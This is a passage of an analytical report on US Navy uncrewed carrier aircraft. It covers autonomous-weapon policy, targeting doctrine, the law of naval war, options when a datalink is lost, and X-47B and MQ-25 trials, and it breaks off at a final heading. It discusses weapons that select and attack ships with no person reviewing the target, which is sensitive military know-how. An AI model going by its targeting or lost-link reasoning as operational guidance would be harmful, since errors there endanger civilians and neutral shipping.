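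As Horowitz said in 2023, the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. It only requires approval, and the approvals are not public. The text therefore can't support Just Security's inference that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Just Security adds that no report contradicts this, which is some evidence for it.

When an autonomous weapon uses AI, the directive's reviewers must check it against the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan the Pentagon hasn't finished carrying out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts still incomplete in April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The office responsible for the plan had filled three of its ten posts as of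 February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That council is separate from the working group that prepares weapon reviews, so the findings don't show that anyone approved a weapon carelessly.

The same audit briefly describes individual projects, some of them for target recognition. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Those guidelines cover AI in general, and a project can depart from them without breaking the rule on who selects a target. But the Navy's CCA would depend on the same kind of recognition software, and the directive alone doesn't show how closely its developers will follow the rules.

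## How targets are approved under naval doctrine and the law of war

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons governs which aircraft the Navy may field. Permission to attack a particular ship comes through the targeting process, which US forces use for both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (September 28, 2018) sets out this process. Commanders must follow this doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for a different approach.

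The edition is eight years old, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still teaches the same planning cycle and the same six steps for urgent targets. The detailed procedures for urgent targets are in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), from ALSSA, a centre that writes procedures for all the services. Its distribution is restricted, so outsiders can read who should approve an attack, but not how long a watch officer has to answer.

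### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

Deliberate targeting, the slower process, begins with the joint force commander, who leads all the US forces in an operation and sets objectives and priorities. Analysts study how the enemy's forces fit together, propose targets, and track which are restricted or on a no-strike list. Specialists then match weapons to targets. The commander approves, changes or rejects the resulting priority list, and may delegate that approval. Staff plan air attacks about 72 hours ahead and usually handle at least five daily orders at once.

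Dynamic targeting is for targets that staff did not know about or had not planned to attack in the current cycle. Its six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a patrol aircraft detects four ships (find). Other sensors establish what the ships are, where they are and how long they will stay within reach (fix), then keep watching them (track). Staff check the proposed attack against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and get a decision (target). An aircraft receives the order and attacks (engage), and sensors then check the damage (assess).

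Many attacks on ships would mix deliberate and dynamic targeting. The doctrine has a category of "on-call" targets, for which staff plan an attack in advance but set no time because they expect to locate the target later. A flotilla that the Navy expects to fight would fit this category well. It might be on an approved list for days before staff used dynamic targeting to locate it on the day of the attack.

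According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the six steps serve during the mission to confirm earlier decisions about planned targets, and sometimes to change or cancel them. In a crewed strike, the pilot does much of this without anyone having to arrange it, but for an uncrewed aircraft, somebody has to decide in advance who will do it and with what information.

### Identification and collateral damage

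Positive identification means establishing what a target is from its observed characteristics. The evidence can be visual, or it can come from the target's radar and radio emissions, electronic "friend or foe" systems or other physical measurements. The definition doesn't require a person to do the observing, so software that matches a ship's outline and radar signals to a library could arguably supply positive identification. A crewed fighter's sensors already do part of this work. But the doctrine assigns the next step, validating the target, to "operations personnel". Validation includes checking the target against the law and the rules of engagement.

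A second check, combat identification, means characterising the objects in the area well enough to support a decision to attack. It has to happen before the attack and continue during it, in case something changes. If the sensors lose track of the target, staff will probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps find the target again.

Collateral damage estimation is the staff's forecast of harm to civilians and civilian property. Planners make one for each type of weapon they might use against a target. The estimate may be close to zero for a warship alone in open ocean, but higher for the same warship beside a ferry terminal. Its accuracy depends on how well the staff knows what is near the target when the weapon arrives, so it goes out of date when the target's reported position does. The publication's appendix on automation warns that automatic weather data could similarly lead commanders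 to make risky decisions based on inaccurate or expired information.

### Who may say yes

Senior commanders hold engagement authority and delegate it down the chain of command. The joint force commander usually assigns a maritime commander an area of sea, where that officer sets target priorities, desired effects and the timing of attacks. Below the maritime commander, the composite warfare commander is responsible for dynamic targeting and directs all of a naval force's fighting. Subordinate warfare commanders each run one part of it, such as air defence or attacks on ships. Only the joint force commander may designate a "time-sensitive target", one so important or dangerous that it justifies diverting forces and accepting extra risk. The doctrine's example is a vessel carrying weapons of mass destruction that has just appeared near the force.

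The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise giving authority over those urgent targets to whichever command post has the best information and direct communications with the crews. This is sensible for crewed aircraft. But when an uncrewed aircraft is 1,000 nautical miles out, the best information may be in a surveillance aircraft near the target, the control station may be on the carrier, and the link between them may be down. A commander could delegate authority to the surveillance crew if they can send orders to the uncrewed aircraft, but if they can't, nobody has both the best information and direct communications with it.

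Rules of engagement limit what the holder of this authority can permit. A hypothetical but plausible rule might allow attacks on enemy warships in a certain area, provided two independent sensors agree on the identification and no passenger ship is within three miles. Software could check the distance fairly easily, but it would have more trouble determining whether the two sensors are independent if both feed the same recognition program.

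A commander can give permission before launch or in flight. In-flight permission comes after the aircraft or another sensor has found the target, so the commander can judge the actual situation, but it depends on communications. The doctrine requires that those carrying out the attack receive the order and understand it. A pilot can read an order back or question it. An uncrewed aircraft can send a digital acknowledgement, which proves that the message arrived, but engineers have to establish in testing whether the software will interpret a phrase such as "the northern group" as the commander meant it.

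A commander who approves an attack before launch assumes that the target will be the same, and its surroundings similar, when the weapon arrives. Crewed aircraft often fly with this kind of approval, which works partly because the pilot makes another judgment on arrival. If there is no pilot, the commander's approval is the last human decision in the strike unless someone arranges a later one.

### What the law asks of the people who approve

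Four duties under the law of war matter most here.

- Distinction means attacking only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An object that isn't plainly military qualifies only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
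- Precautions are the practical steps that reduce the risk to civilians: gathering information, choosing the weapon and the timing, and giving a warning where circumstances allow.
- The duty to cancel applies when the facts turn out to be wrong. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful one, the attackers must call off or suspend the attack.

Proportionality is the hardest rule to automate. A program can estimate that a missile fired at a warship will probably kill nine people on a nearby fishing boat, but whether that collateral damage is excessive also depends on the military advantage of sinking the warship that day.

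The duty to cancel an attack raises a different problem because it applies only once a reason to cancel becomes apparent to someone. Suppose the aircraft's camera records a hospital ship's red crosses, but the software misreads them and no person sees the picture. It is hard to name anyone who failed to cancel. One answer is that the commander neglected a precaution by choosing not to keep a person watching when that was feasible. However, navies have fired long-range missiles for decades without being able to recall many of them, and few lawyers think that this alone makes such missiles unlawful. This argument is strongest for missiles aimed at a fixed place or a ship just over the horizon, and weaker for a jet that flies for over two hours, carries a camera and could have sent a picture back.

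These duties vary among allies. Defense One (2023) notes that the United States has not joined all the law-of-war treaties that many NATO members have, and does not accept all their provisions as binding customary law. One treaty it has not joined is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which has the most detailed rules on attacks. US doctrine still contains all four duties in some form, so the difference in practice is smaller than the treaty gap suggests.

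### What is special at sea

Two texts collect most of the rules for naval war. Lawyers and naval experts completed the text of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) in 1994. It binds no state by itself, but navies and lawyers use it widely. American commanders also have the U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), known as NWP 1-14M. The handbook counts the armed forces' uncrewed aircraft as military aircraft, so the lack of a pilot doesn't in itself make an attack unlawful.

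On land, attackers often have to work out whether a building has a military use, while at sea much depends on a vessel's status and what it is doing. The table simplifies the San Remo rules.

| Vessel | When an attack may be lawful | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy warship | At any time outside neutral waters, without warning | That it belongs to the enemy and hasn't surrendered |
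| Enemy merchant ship | If, for example, it joins the fighting, resists capture, sails in a warship convoy or carries military cargo | Its conduct or its cargo, as well as its nationality |
| Neutral merchant ship | In narrower cases, such as acting as an enemy auxiliary, or clearly refusing to stop after a warning when there are good grounds to suspect contraband | Its conduct, and usually whether someone has warned it |
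| Hospital ship | Only if it seriously breaks the conditions of its protection, and as a last resort | Its markings, its conduct and its response to warnings |

An enemy warship is the easiest target for software to assess. Its shape and radars are distinctive, its crew are nearly all combatants, and it is a lawful target whether it is fighting or at anchor. The main exception is a ship that has surrendered, and a recognition program trained on ships' outlines may not recognize lowered flags or crews getting into lifeboats. Survivors in the water are also legally protected, which matters if a second aircraft arrives after the first has hit the ship.

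Merchant ships are much harder to assess as targets. Two tankers may differ only in what they carry or whose orders they follow, and radar can't detect either. Some of the rules also assume that someone orders the ship to stop and the crew complies or refuses. An operator could communicate with the crew through the aircraft's radio as long as the link to the aircraft holds.

American and allied lawyers also disagree about which merchant ships count as military objectives. US doctrine includes objects that support the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, and the US Navy handbook applies that idea to merchant shipping. An enemy tanker exporting oil to pay for the war could therefore qualify. The San Remo Manual requires an effective contribution to military action, and many allied lawyers think export earnings are too remote from the fighting to count. A target library built on the American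 view might include ships that a British or French commander would refuse to attack.

The International Institute of Humanitarian Law text defines an attack as an act of violence "whether in offence or in defence". The legal duties therefore apply when an aircraft shoots down a missile aimed at its carrier, although US policy exempts that kind of weapon from senior review. Belligerents must also have "due regard" for the rights of neutral states in waters such as the zones where those states control fishing and seabed resources. In much of the western Pacific, an operator setting a search area for an aircraft would have to consider whose waters it includes.

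### One flotilla, two hours later

A strike commander approves an attack on a flotilla of four ships 1,000 nautical miles from the carrier. If the report of the flotilla's position is fresh and the aircraft leaves at once, flying at 460 knots, it arrives in about 2.2 hours (1,000 ÷ 460). By then, ships making 30 knots could have gone about 65.2 nautical miles in any direction, so they could be anywhere in a circle of about 13,400 square nautical miles (π × 65.2²).

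If another sensor sees the flotilla 20 minutes before the aircraft arrives, the radius falls to 10 nautical miles and the area to about 314 square nautical miles. Reducing the report's age by a factor of about six and a half makes the area more than 40 times smaller, because the area grows with the square of the time since the sighting.

The next table shows rounded radii, but the areas are calculated from the exact values. The last column assumes, for illustration, one merchant ship per 200 square nautical miles of sea.

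| Age of the last position report | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Merchant ships inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10 | 314 | 1 or 2 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | 3 or 4 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 2,830 | 14 |
| 2.2 hours | 65 | 13,400 | 67 |
| 2.7 hours | 80 | 20,200 | 101 |

These are upper limits. Few ships hold 30 knots for hours, coastlines block some directions, and a commander who knows the flotilla's destination can rule out most of the circle. But an enemy who expects an attack has good reason to change course. The ships may also split up, and two that steam in opposite directions at full speed could be 130 nautical miles apart when the aircraft arrives.

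The commander approved an attack on four particular ships. If the aircraft arrives with only the old report, it must use a description to search a large area of sea that holds perhaps 67 merchant ships and possibly other navies' warships. It may well find the right four, but the software would be selecting ships that look like the approved ones, and no person would have checked that they are the same ships. Once the four have scattered, they may no longer count as a "specific target group" under US policy. Just Security adds that if drones hunt down the remnants of a scattered formation and break the law of war in doing so, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible.

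Several measures would restore some of the lost precision, at different costs.

A position update shrinks the circle. The aircraft can receive the update without transmitting, so it can remain hard to detect. A surveillance aircraft or satellite could supply the data. The update also confirms the ships' identity only if the sensor has tracked them without a break or identified them again. Otherwise, the four ships it reports may be different ships of about the same size.

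A commander can set a time limit on the permission to attack. If the limit is 30 minutes after the last confirmed sighting, the area never exceeds about 707 square nautical miles. On a 2.2-hour flight, this limit rules out any attack based on the original report alone, which may be what the commander wants. It also lets the enemy defeat the mission by blocking updates.

An area limit could instead confine attacks to a box 20 nautical miles on each side. The box would cover 400 square nautical miles, only about 3 percent of the large circle, so the flotilla may easily have left it. The limit would prevent an attack on a ship 60 miles away, but a neutral frigate inside the box would be in as much danger as before. The Pentagon's directive doesn't specify how tight either kind of limit should be.

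A new human decision restores the most control. If the aircraft sends back an image of the ships and their surroundings, a person can compare them with the target description, look for anyone who shouldn't be there and judge proportionality again. This requires a two-way link, and the transmission may reveal the aircraft. The person also needs evidence besides the software's label. A 2026 article in The Cove, a professional-development site for the Australian Army, proposes five questions for the legal officer in this situation. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". For a ship, that evidence might be a radio intercept or a satellite picture taken an hour earlier.

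### When the link drops during the strike

Someone has to decide before launch what the aircraft will do if it loses contact on the way to the target. It can return, hold, continue to a target that a person has already selected, or choose a target itself. A person chooses the option in every case, but the options differ greatly in how much of the original targeting decision they preserve.

Returning is the most cautious option, because no attack happens without the approval the commander meant to give. But if the aircraft always turns back, a jammer becomes a cheap and reliable defence, and the enemy ships survive to fire at the carrier. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the war. A commander enforcing a blockade can usually send the aircraft back the next day, but one whose carrier is under attack may not get another chance.

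Holding, or circling until the link recovers, keeps the decision with a person but uses up fuel while the last position report gets older. In the flotilla example, half an hour of circling adds 15 nautical miles to the radius and increases the area from 13,400 to about 20,200 square nautical miles. Holding therefore helps most if the aircraft can keep the ships in view while it waits.

An aircraft that continues to a preselected target may follow the commander's original decision closely or only loosely. If the target is a bunker at known coordinates, the aircraft attacks what the commander chose, although nobody can call off the attack if a bus convoy stops outside. A ship's identity is also secure if the aircraft has tracked it without interruption since a person selected it. If the aircraft has to search for the ship again, it has only a description to match and could attack a different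 ship.

According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American munition that circles before it dives, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. Human operators flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive, so there was little time for circumstances to change between a person's decision and the impact. If a carrier aircraft lost its link an hour from the target and continued its attack, the risk of error would be far greater because more could change before impact.

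If the aircraft selects a new target itself, people decide only the area, the time, the kinds of target and the rules. No person has looked at the particular ship that the weapon hits. Just Security, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reports that the V2U, a Russian munition in use since February 2025, can select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. A US aircraft built to select and attack targets on its own after losing its communications link would need senior approval.

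A commander could also combine these options. The aircraft might hold for ten minutes, then attack only if it has tracked the selected ship without a break and no other vessel is within a set distance. Otherwise, it would return. This preserves more of the original decision than an order simply to continue, and engineers could test each condition by cutting the link in a trial. The weakness is that the software may confuse two similar ships that pass close together and wrongly report that it never lost the selected one.

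### The wording of British, French and NATO policy

Britain, France and NATO all want people involved in the use of such weapons, but they word this differently. The Cove quotes the British and NATO texts alongside the American one. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (November 2024 version) calls for "appropriate human oversight". The wider British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), uses the phrase "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement".

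Control seems to mean directing a machine rather than just watching it work, as oversight suggests. The 2022 British policy reduces this conflict by accepting either real-time supervision or limits people set beforehand as human involvement. A British commander could therefore send an aircraft after the flotilla with tight limits on time and area and no live link, as long as those limits suited the context. The phrases themselves don't specify how old a position report may be.

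NATO's 2021 AI principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". They cover every military use of AI, including maintenance and logistics, so they are less specific about weapons than the British or American texts. The responsibility requirement has the most practical effect, because it means a person must answer for each attack. But that person could have approved the target hours earlier, or approved only the area.

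France bases its main restriction on the type of weapon. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France refused to entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond any human control. In 2021 the ministry's defence ethics committee rejected lethal weapons that could change their own rules of operation outside a set framework and act without commanders assessing the situation. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, which may include identifying and engaging targets, if commanders assess the situation and set the limits.

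The French definition of a fully autonomous weapon is narrower than the American definition of an autonomous one. An aircraft that hunts any enemy warship in a defined area of sea under fixed rules is autonomous under US policy, but it would probably count as partly autonomous under the French committee's definition, because it can't rewrite its rules and a commander has set the area. France's rejection of "fully autonomous" weapons may therefore exclude fewer aircraft than it appears to.

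Allies in the same operation may follow different targeting rules. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, records that the United States has reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations and objects to the NATO definitions of a target and of distinction. In The Cove's imagined scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from a partner's AI and asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Allies flying a mixed group of carrier aircraft would need to answer that question before launch and set each aircraft's target list and lost-link settings to match.

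## What trials at sea show about launch, deck movement and landing

The rules on targets presuppose an aircraft that can take off from a carrier and land on it again with no pilot aboard. The US Navy tested this with its two unarmed X-47Bs between 2013 and 2015, and now plans to do it routinely with the MQ-25 tanker. In both programmes, software took over most of the pilot's flying, and the flight deck crew still made nearly all of their own decisions.

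### Moving and launching the X-47B

Northrop Grumman (2012) developed a wireless handheld controller for the X-47B so that the yellow-shirted directors could keep using hand signals. A deck operator, a new role, stood behind the director and entered each signal as a digital command. The controller could set the engine's thrust, roll the aircraft forward, brake and turn the nose wheel. The software did not determine where the aircraft went on deck.

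This kept the director's authority intact but put one more person on a crowded deck. The first operators were two Northrop Grumman employees, not sailors, who taxied the aircraft from the ship's lift to the catapult for its first launch (Walter, 2013, *X-47B UCAS aboard USS George H.W. Bush*). The Navy wants no extra deck crew for its planned armed jet, so the operator's job would have to disappear or pass to the director.

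The X-47B was first launched from a carrier on May 14, 2013. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous X-47B Jet Fighter Makes Historic First Launch From An Aircraft Carrier* (2013), whose reporter was on deck, the wingtip lights flashed in place of a pilot's salute. The catapult officer then gave the signal to launch, as for any other aircraft. AIN's *X-47B Completes First Catapult Launch from Carrier Deck* (2013) reports that deck and mission operators controlled the aircraft at take-off. "Mission operator" was the X-47B team's name for the air vehicle operator, who commands the aircraft from a control station. These operators and the aircraft's automatic checks seem to have shared the pilot's part in the launch decision, while the catapult officer's part stayed the same.

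The X-47B made two low passes over the ship, one of them 50 feet above the deck, and then flew to the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. During the flight, the ship's operator handed control to another operator ashore, according to *A 'watershed event'* (2013) by the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR). The aircraft couldn't have landed on the carrier that day because it hadn't yet made the number of arrested landings on a runway that Navy rules required.

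In November 2013, a communications fault aboard USS Theodore Roosevelt kept controllers from advancing the aircraft's throttle past idle. They launched it about two hours later, according to USNI News (2013). An aircraft that loses its link on deck stays still with its engine idling, which is fairly safe, but it may block a catapult that other aircraft need.

### How an automatic landing works

On a perfect approach to the carrier George H.W. Bush, the tailhook passes 12.5 feet above the stern, descending at 3.5 degrees, and meets the deck 205 feet further on (Tucker, 2013, *Talking to No One*). A hook one foot too high touches down about 16 feet too far along the deck (1 ÷ tan 3.5°).

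The aircraft first needs to know its position relative to the ship. Ordinary GPS can be wrong by several metres. The Joint Precision Approach and Landing System (JPALS) uses receivers on both the ship and the aircraft. Satellite and atmospheric errors affect both receivers almost equally, so most of the error cancels when software subtracts one position from the other. JPALS also measures the phase of the GPS radio waves. One of the two waves it uses is about 19 centimetres long, so a fraction of a wave corresponds to a few centimetres, once the software has worked out the number of whole waves. Stanford's *Joint Precision Approach and Landing System (JPALS)* puts the accuracy at better than 10 to 20 centimetres, relative to a moving point on the ship whose position the ship broadcasts to the aircraft. The X-47B also navigated by relative GPS, years before JPALS entered service.

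The deck also pitches, rolls and heaves. The ship measures this motion with inertial sensors and adds it to the corrections it transmits. Aviation Today (2006) reported that the design target was guidance within 6 inches of the ideal path, with an error of more than 3.6 feet no more than once in 10 million landings.

Kistyarev and Wang (2024), in *Unmanned F/A-18 Aircraft Landing Control on Aircraft Carrier in Adverse Conditions*, simulated an uncrewed fighter and set out the usual way of turning a position into steering:

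1. The software draws an ideal path back and upwards from the touchdown point.
2. It compares the aircraft's height with that path. Half a nautical mile out, for example, an aircraft on a 3.5-degree path should be about 186 feet above the touchdown point. If it is at 190 feet, the error is 4 feet.
3. A guidance controller converts the error into a rate of descent that will remove it.
4. Another controller converts that rate into an angle for the aircraft's nose and moves the tail surfaces to reach it.
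5. Meanwhile, a separate controller works the throttle to hold the airspeed steady.

The touchdown point in the model is 81 metres from the ship's centre of mass, so when the ship pitches by 3 degrees, that point rises or falls by about 4.2 metres (81 × sin 3°). If the aircraft did not correct for the change, it would touch down almost 70 metres from where it should.

In the older radar-based system that Kistyarev and Wang describe, the aircraft aims at the average position of the touchdown point for most of the approach and follows the actual deck only in the last 12 seconds. Following every wave from miles away would not help, because the deck will rise and fall several times before the aircraft arrives. Even in the last 12 seconds, the aircraft has to aim at a forecast of the deck's position because it responds with a delay. The engine in their model takes about 0.6 seconds to deliver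 most of a change in thrust.

Wind may be the harder problem. Kistyarev and Wang cite a comparison of three guidance controllers that worked in calm air but all failed once the simulation included turbulence. Air flowing around a carrier's tower creates turbulence behind the stern, which pilots call the burble. During the November 2013 trials, engineers compared the X-47B's actual and planned touchdown points, partly to see how well it handled the burble.

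### Who could break off a landing

A landing signal officer talks to pilots by radio and signals with lights, but an uncrewed aircraft cannot reliably follow either, so the Navy had to turn these signals into data. It tested the result in 2011 by having software meant for the X-47B land an F/A-18D on USS Dwight D. Eisenhower, with a pilot aboard for safety. According to The BayNet, the team put the aircraft, its operator and the ship's controllers on the same digital network.

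Lieutenant Commander James Reynolds was the landing signal officer for the first X-47B landings, and used the same hand switch that is used for crewed jets. As Tucker describes it, the switch turned on the usual lights and also sent the aircraft a digital message. Reynolds took over each approach a little more than a mile from the ship. The air vehicle operator radioed that the aircraft was on approach, and Reynolds then pressed the switch to send permission to land. If no message arrived, the aircraft would go around at 200 feet above the water.

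The X-47B needed Reynolds's consent, which put a person in the loop, whereas the landing signal officer for a crewed jet is closer to being on the loop. If the link had broken, the X-47B would have gone around again. The 200-foot check comes roughly 12 seconds before touchdown, assuming the deck is 60 feet above the water and the aircraft sinks at about 12 feet per second relative to the deck.

After that check, the landing signal officer, other people aboard and the aircraft's own software could all still trigger a wave-off. By November 2013 the ship's tower could send one too. The X-47B's software had always allowed wave-offs from the tower, but the Navy hadn't used that feature in the summer trials.

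In the last three and a half seconds, the software no longer triggered wave-offs, so only the landing signal officer could order one. This was probably because a very late wave-off can cause an accident. An aircraft that has begun to climb may catch a cable in mid-air and slam onto the deck. The officer has little time to use this authority. On the same assumptions, the aircraft is about 42 feet above the deck when this period begins. If the officer takes half a second to react and the engine takes another 0.6 seconds to respond, a little over two seconds remain to stop the descent.

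The X-47B used its automatic wave-off on July 10, 2013, during its third approach of the day to George H.W. Bush. It had already landed twice and was about four miles out, some two minutes from touchdown, when one of its three navigation computers produced a result that did not match the other two. According to Breaking Defense (2013), the software broke off the approach without waiting for a human command, and the aircraft flew past the ship.

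Two matching computers could have outvoted the third, and that might have been good enough in a less dangerous place. But if those two had then disagreed, the software would have had no majority to rely on. Captain Jaime Engdahl, who ran the programme, said that so close to people and other aircraft, "you just have to be sure." The software made the urgent decision itself, and the aircraft reported the fault to its controllers, who made the less urgent decision to send it to an airfield ashore.

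### Eleven landings, and how quickly the deck cleared

The Navy attempted another arrested landing on July 15, but a minor problem with the test instruments sent the aircraft back to Patuxent River before it reached the deck. That made two successes in four attempts. FlightGlobal (2013) concluded that the programme would miss one of its stated goals, whereas Tucker, writing for the Navy, reported that it completed all its objectives for the carrier phase. Neither failure damaged anything, and the July 10 one showed a safety feature working, but both mattered because the system has to bring every aircraft back.

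NAVAIR's *UCAS demo timeline* lists 16 precision approaches in the 2013 trials aboard George H.W. Bush. That figure is the sum of the planned wave-offs, arrested landings and touch-and-goes, in which the aircraft touches the deck with its hook up and takes off again. It therefore apparently leaves out the approach that the software broke off. NAVAIR's *Navy X-47B Unmanned Combat Air System completes carrier tests* (2013) covers the November trials, which took place in stronger and more varied winds, and NAVAIR's *X-47B achieves new set of firsts aboard USS Theodore Roosevelt* covers the August 2014 trials.

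| Trial | Catapult launches | Touch-and-goes | Arrested landings | Wave-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George H.W. Bush, May to July 2013 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 5 planned; 1 by the software after a fault |
| Theodore Roosevelt, November 2013 | 5 | 21 | 5 | 5 on command, 2 by the software |
| Theodore Roosevelt, August 2014 | 5 | 9 | 4 | Not reported |
| Total | 13 | 39 | 11 | |

In the August 2014 trials, the X-47B flew in the landing pattern with a crewed jet for the first time. On August 17 the ship launched an F/A-18 and an X-47B. After eight minutes in the air, the X-47B caught a cable, folded its wings and began to taxi clear. A deck operator manually steered it out of the way so that the F/A-18 could land close behind, according to CHIPS's *X-47B Returns* (2014).

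The aim was to keep launches and landings 90 seconds apart. NAVAIR reported that the two aircraft managed this, but did not say how many times. Engineers had achieved the gains by redesigning the mechanism that retracts the tailhook and changing the software so that the wings folded sooner. An uncrewed aircraft's ability to keep up with the others therefore depends as much on its hook, its wings and the person with the controller as on how well it flies.

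Accounts of these trials use the word "control" loosely. Northrop Grumman (2014) wrote that operators aboard the ship had "full control" during the flights with the F/A-18. NAVAIR had described the 2013 operations as autonomous, under the direction of an operator on the ship. Both descriptions can be accurate if the operator chose the manoeuvre and the software flew it, but a reader who saw only the word "control" might think the operator flew the aircraft by hand.

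### Crewed jets landed hands-off first

Automatic carrier landings are much older than the X-47B. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Today in Naval History* records that Lieutenant Commander Don Walker completed the first test of an automatic system aboard USS Antietam on August 12, 1957. On June 13, 1963, two test pilots used production equipment to land an F-4A Phantom and an F-8D Crusader on USS Midway off California. Signals from the ship controlled the flight controls and throttles, according to a Navy chronology reproduced by HistoryCentral. The first operational hands-off landing followed in 1969, aboard USS Saratoga.

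Pilots could also use less automated modes, flying the aircraft themselves by following either commands on a cockpit screen or instructions from a radar operator on the ship. The fully automatic mode worked in bad weather, but the U.S. Naval Institute judges that such systems can't land jets quickly enough. AOPA, the American pilots' association, adds that they need a longer final approach and that their radio signals can reveal the ship's position. "If you transmit, you can be found," says Kindley, whose team worked on the alternative. The 90-second interval in 2014 partly addresses the concern about speed. Relying on radio signals is a bigger problem for an uncrewed aircraft, which has no pilot to take over when the ship stops transmitting.

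The alternative was software that helps the pilot land. The Navy developed it as Magic Carpet and now calls it Precision Landing Mode. It first flew on a Super Hornet in February 2015. According to NAVAIR's *First airborne flights completed for MAGIC CARPET*, it holds the descent path and the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the pilot can concentrate on staying lined up with the deck.

The pilot selects the mode on the final turn and watches the "meatball", a light beside the landing area that appears high or low when the aircraft is. If the aircraft is high, a couple of small taps on the stick bring it back, according to AOPA. Without the software, every correction to the descent also disturbs the speed and alignment, so the pilot has to manage all three at once. With it, the pilot "chooses a path and the computer makes the fine adjustments", according to Breaking Defense. New Super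 Hornet pilots train with the software from their first day, and it has cut carrier training requirements by up to half (NAVAIR, 2021).

A pilot landing today already leaves much of the fine steering to software, but still chooses the path, keeps the aircraft lined up and can break off the landing if something looks wrong. Without a pilot aboard, the software also has to choose the path and keep the aircraft lined up. Responsibility for breaking off the landing falls partly to the landing signal officer and partly to the aircraft's automatic checks.

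### From the X-47B to the MQ-25

The X-47B's last test, on April 22, 2015, took place away from the carrier, off the coast of Maryland and Virginia. The aircraft took on more than 4,000 pounds of fuel from a crewed tanker. According to NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight*, the two aircraft exchanged digital refuelling messages before the X-47B steered its own probe into the basket at the end of the tanker's hose. The MQ-25 will instead pass fuel to crewed jets.

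The MQ-25 was tested on a carrier's deck long before it was ready to fly from one. In December 2021 a Boeing-owned prototype, T1, taxied around George H.W. Bush by day and night, parked, connected to the catapult and cleared the landing area, but didn't launch. Deck operators stood with the yellow-shirted directors and entered the directors' signals on a new handheld device, much as operators had done with the X-47B. A King Air, a small crewed aeroplane, flew JPALS approaches in place of the MQ-25 to collect data on the ship's motion.

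While the ship was in port, Lockheed Martin installed a prototype MD-5 control station in a new room aboard, the Unmanned Aviation Warfare Center. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Completes Initial Carrier Demo for MQ-25 Program* (2021) describes how control of the aircraft will be divided. The director and the deck operator will control it until it reaches the catapult, and again after it lands. In the air, an air vehicle operator in the control room will control it and carry out a pre-planned mission.

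The first production-standard MQ-25A flew from an airport in Illinois on April 25, 2026. The Navy and Boeing had aborted a take-off three days earlier, and UAS Vision's *US Navy’s First Production Boeing MQ-25 Stingray Completes Maiden Flight* (2026) lists the reasons as unknown. According to the U.S. Navy's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026), operators from both organisations controlled the two-hour flight from an MD-5 station. Boeing's *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight* (2026) reports that the operators drew the route and set its waypoints beforehand. Then, "with the push of a few buttons", they had the aircraft taxi, take off, fly the plan and land.

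| | Air vehicle operator | The aircraft's software |
|---|---|---|
| Before flight | Creates the route and sets its waypoints | Nothing until an operator gives a command |
| Taxi ashore, take-off and landing | Gives the command to begin | Steers, and works the engine and flight controls |
| En route | Monitors the aircraft's condition; can change the mission or abort it | Follows the route and manages the aircraft's systems |
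| On a carrier's deck | Hands over to the deck operator | Carries out the deck operator's commands |

Boeing accurately describes the MQ-25's operator as "on the decision-making loop", but the decisions are about flying. An operator who never touches the controls between take-off and landing has handed over only navigation, which the Pentagon's weapons policy does not cover.

Approval for low-rate production came 24 days after the first flight, on May 19. Lobeda reports that the Navy planned to order three aircraft first, with options for three more and then five. The decision was less abrupt than it looks because T1 had flown about 125 hours since 2019, but T1 had never taken off from a ship or landed on one.

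*MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* (Heckert, 2026) describes the next flight, on July 10. The operators again sent commands from an MD-5 station, and the aircraft determined how to execute them while its landing gear went up and down. Boeing had loaded new software beforehand, partly to prepare for flights at a wider range of speeds and altitudes. The long-distance control test from USS Ronald Reagan followed in October, before the aircraft's first carrier trials.

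JPALS is further along than the MQ-25A. The Navy declared it ready for operations in May 2021, after installing the first production set on USS Carl Vinson, and F-35C pilots already use it. NAVAIR's *Navy declares initial operational capability for Joint Precision Approach and Landing System* lists the MQ-25A as a future user. The MD-5 control station will probably outlast the tanker programme. The Navy leads the Pentagon's work on a common control station for three services' collaborative combat aircraft, according to NAVAIR's *US Navy General Atomics and Lockheed Martin Complete Unmanned Aviation Control Station*. Habits that MQ-25 operators form, such as leaving a flight alone unless a warning appears, could therefore carry over to armed aircraft.

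### Landing without GPS

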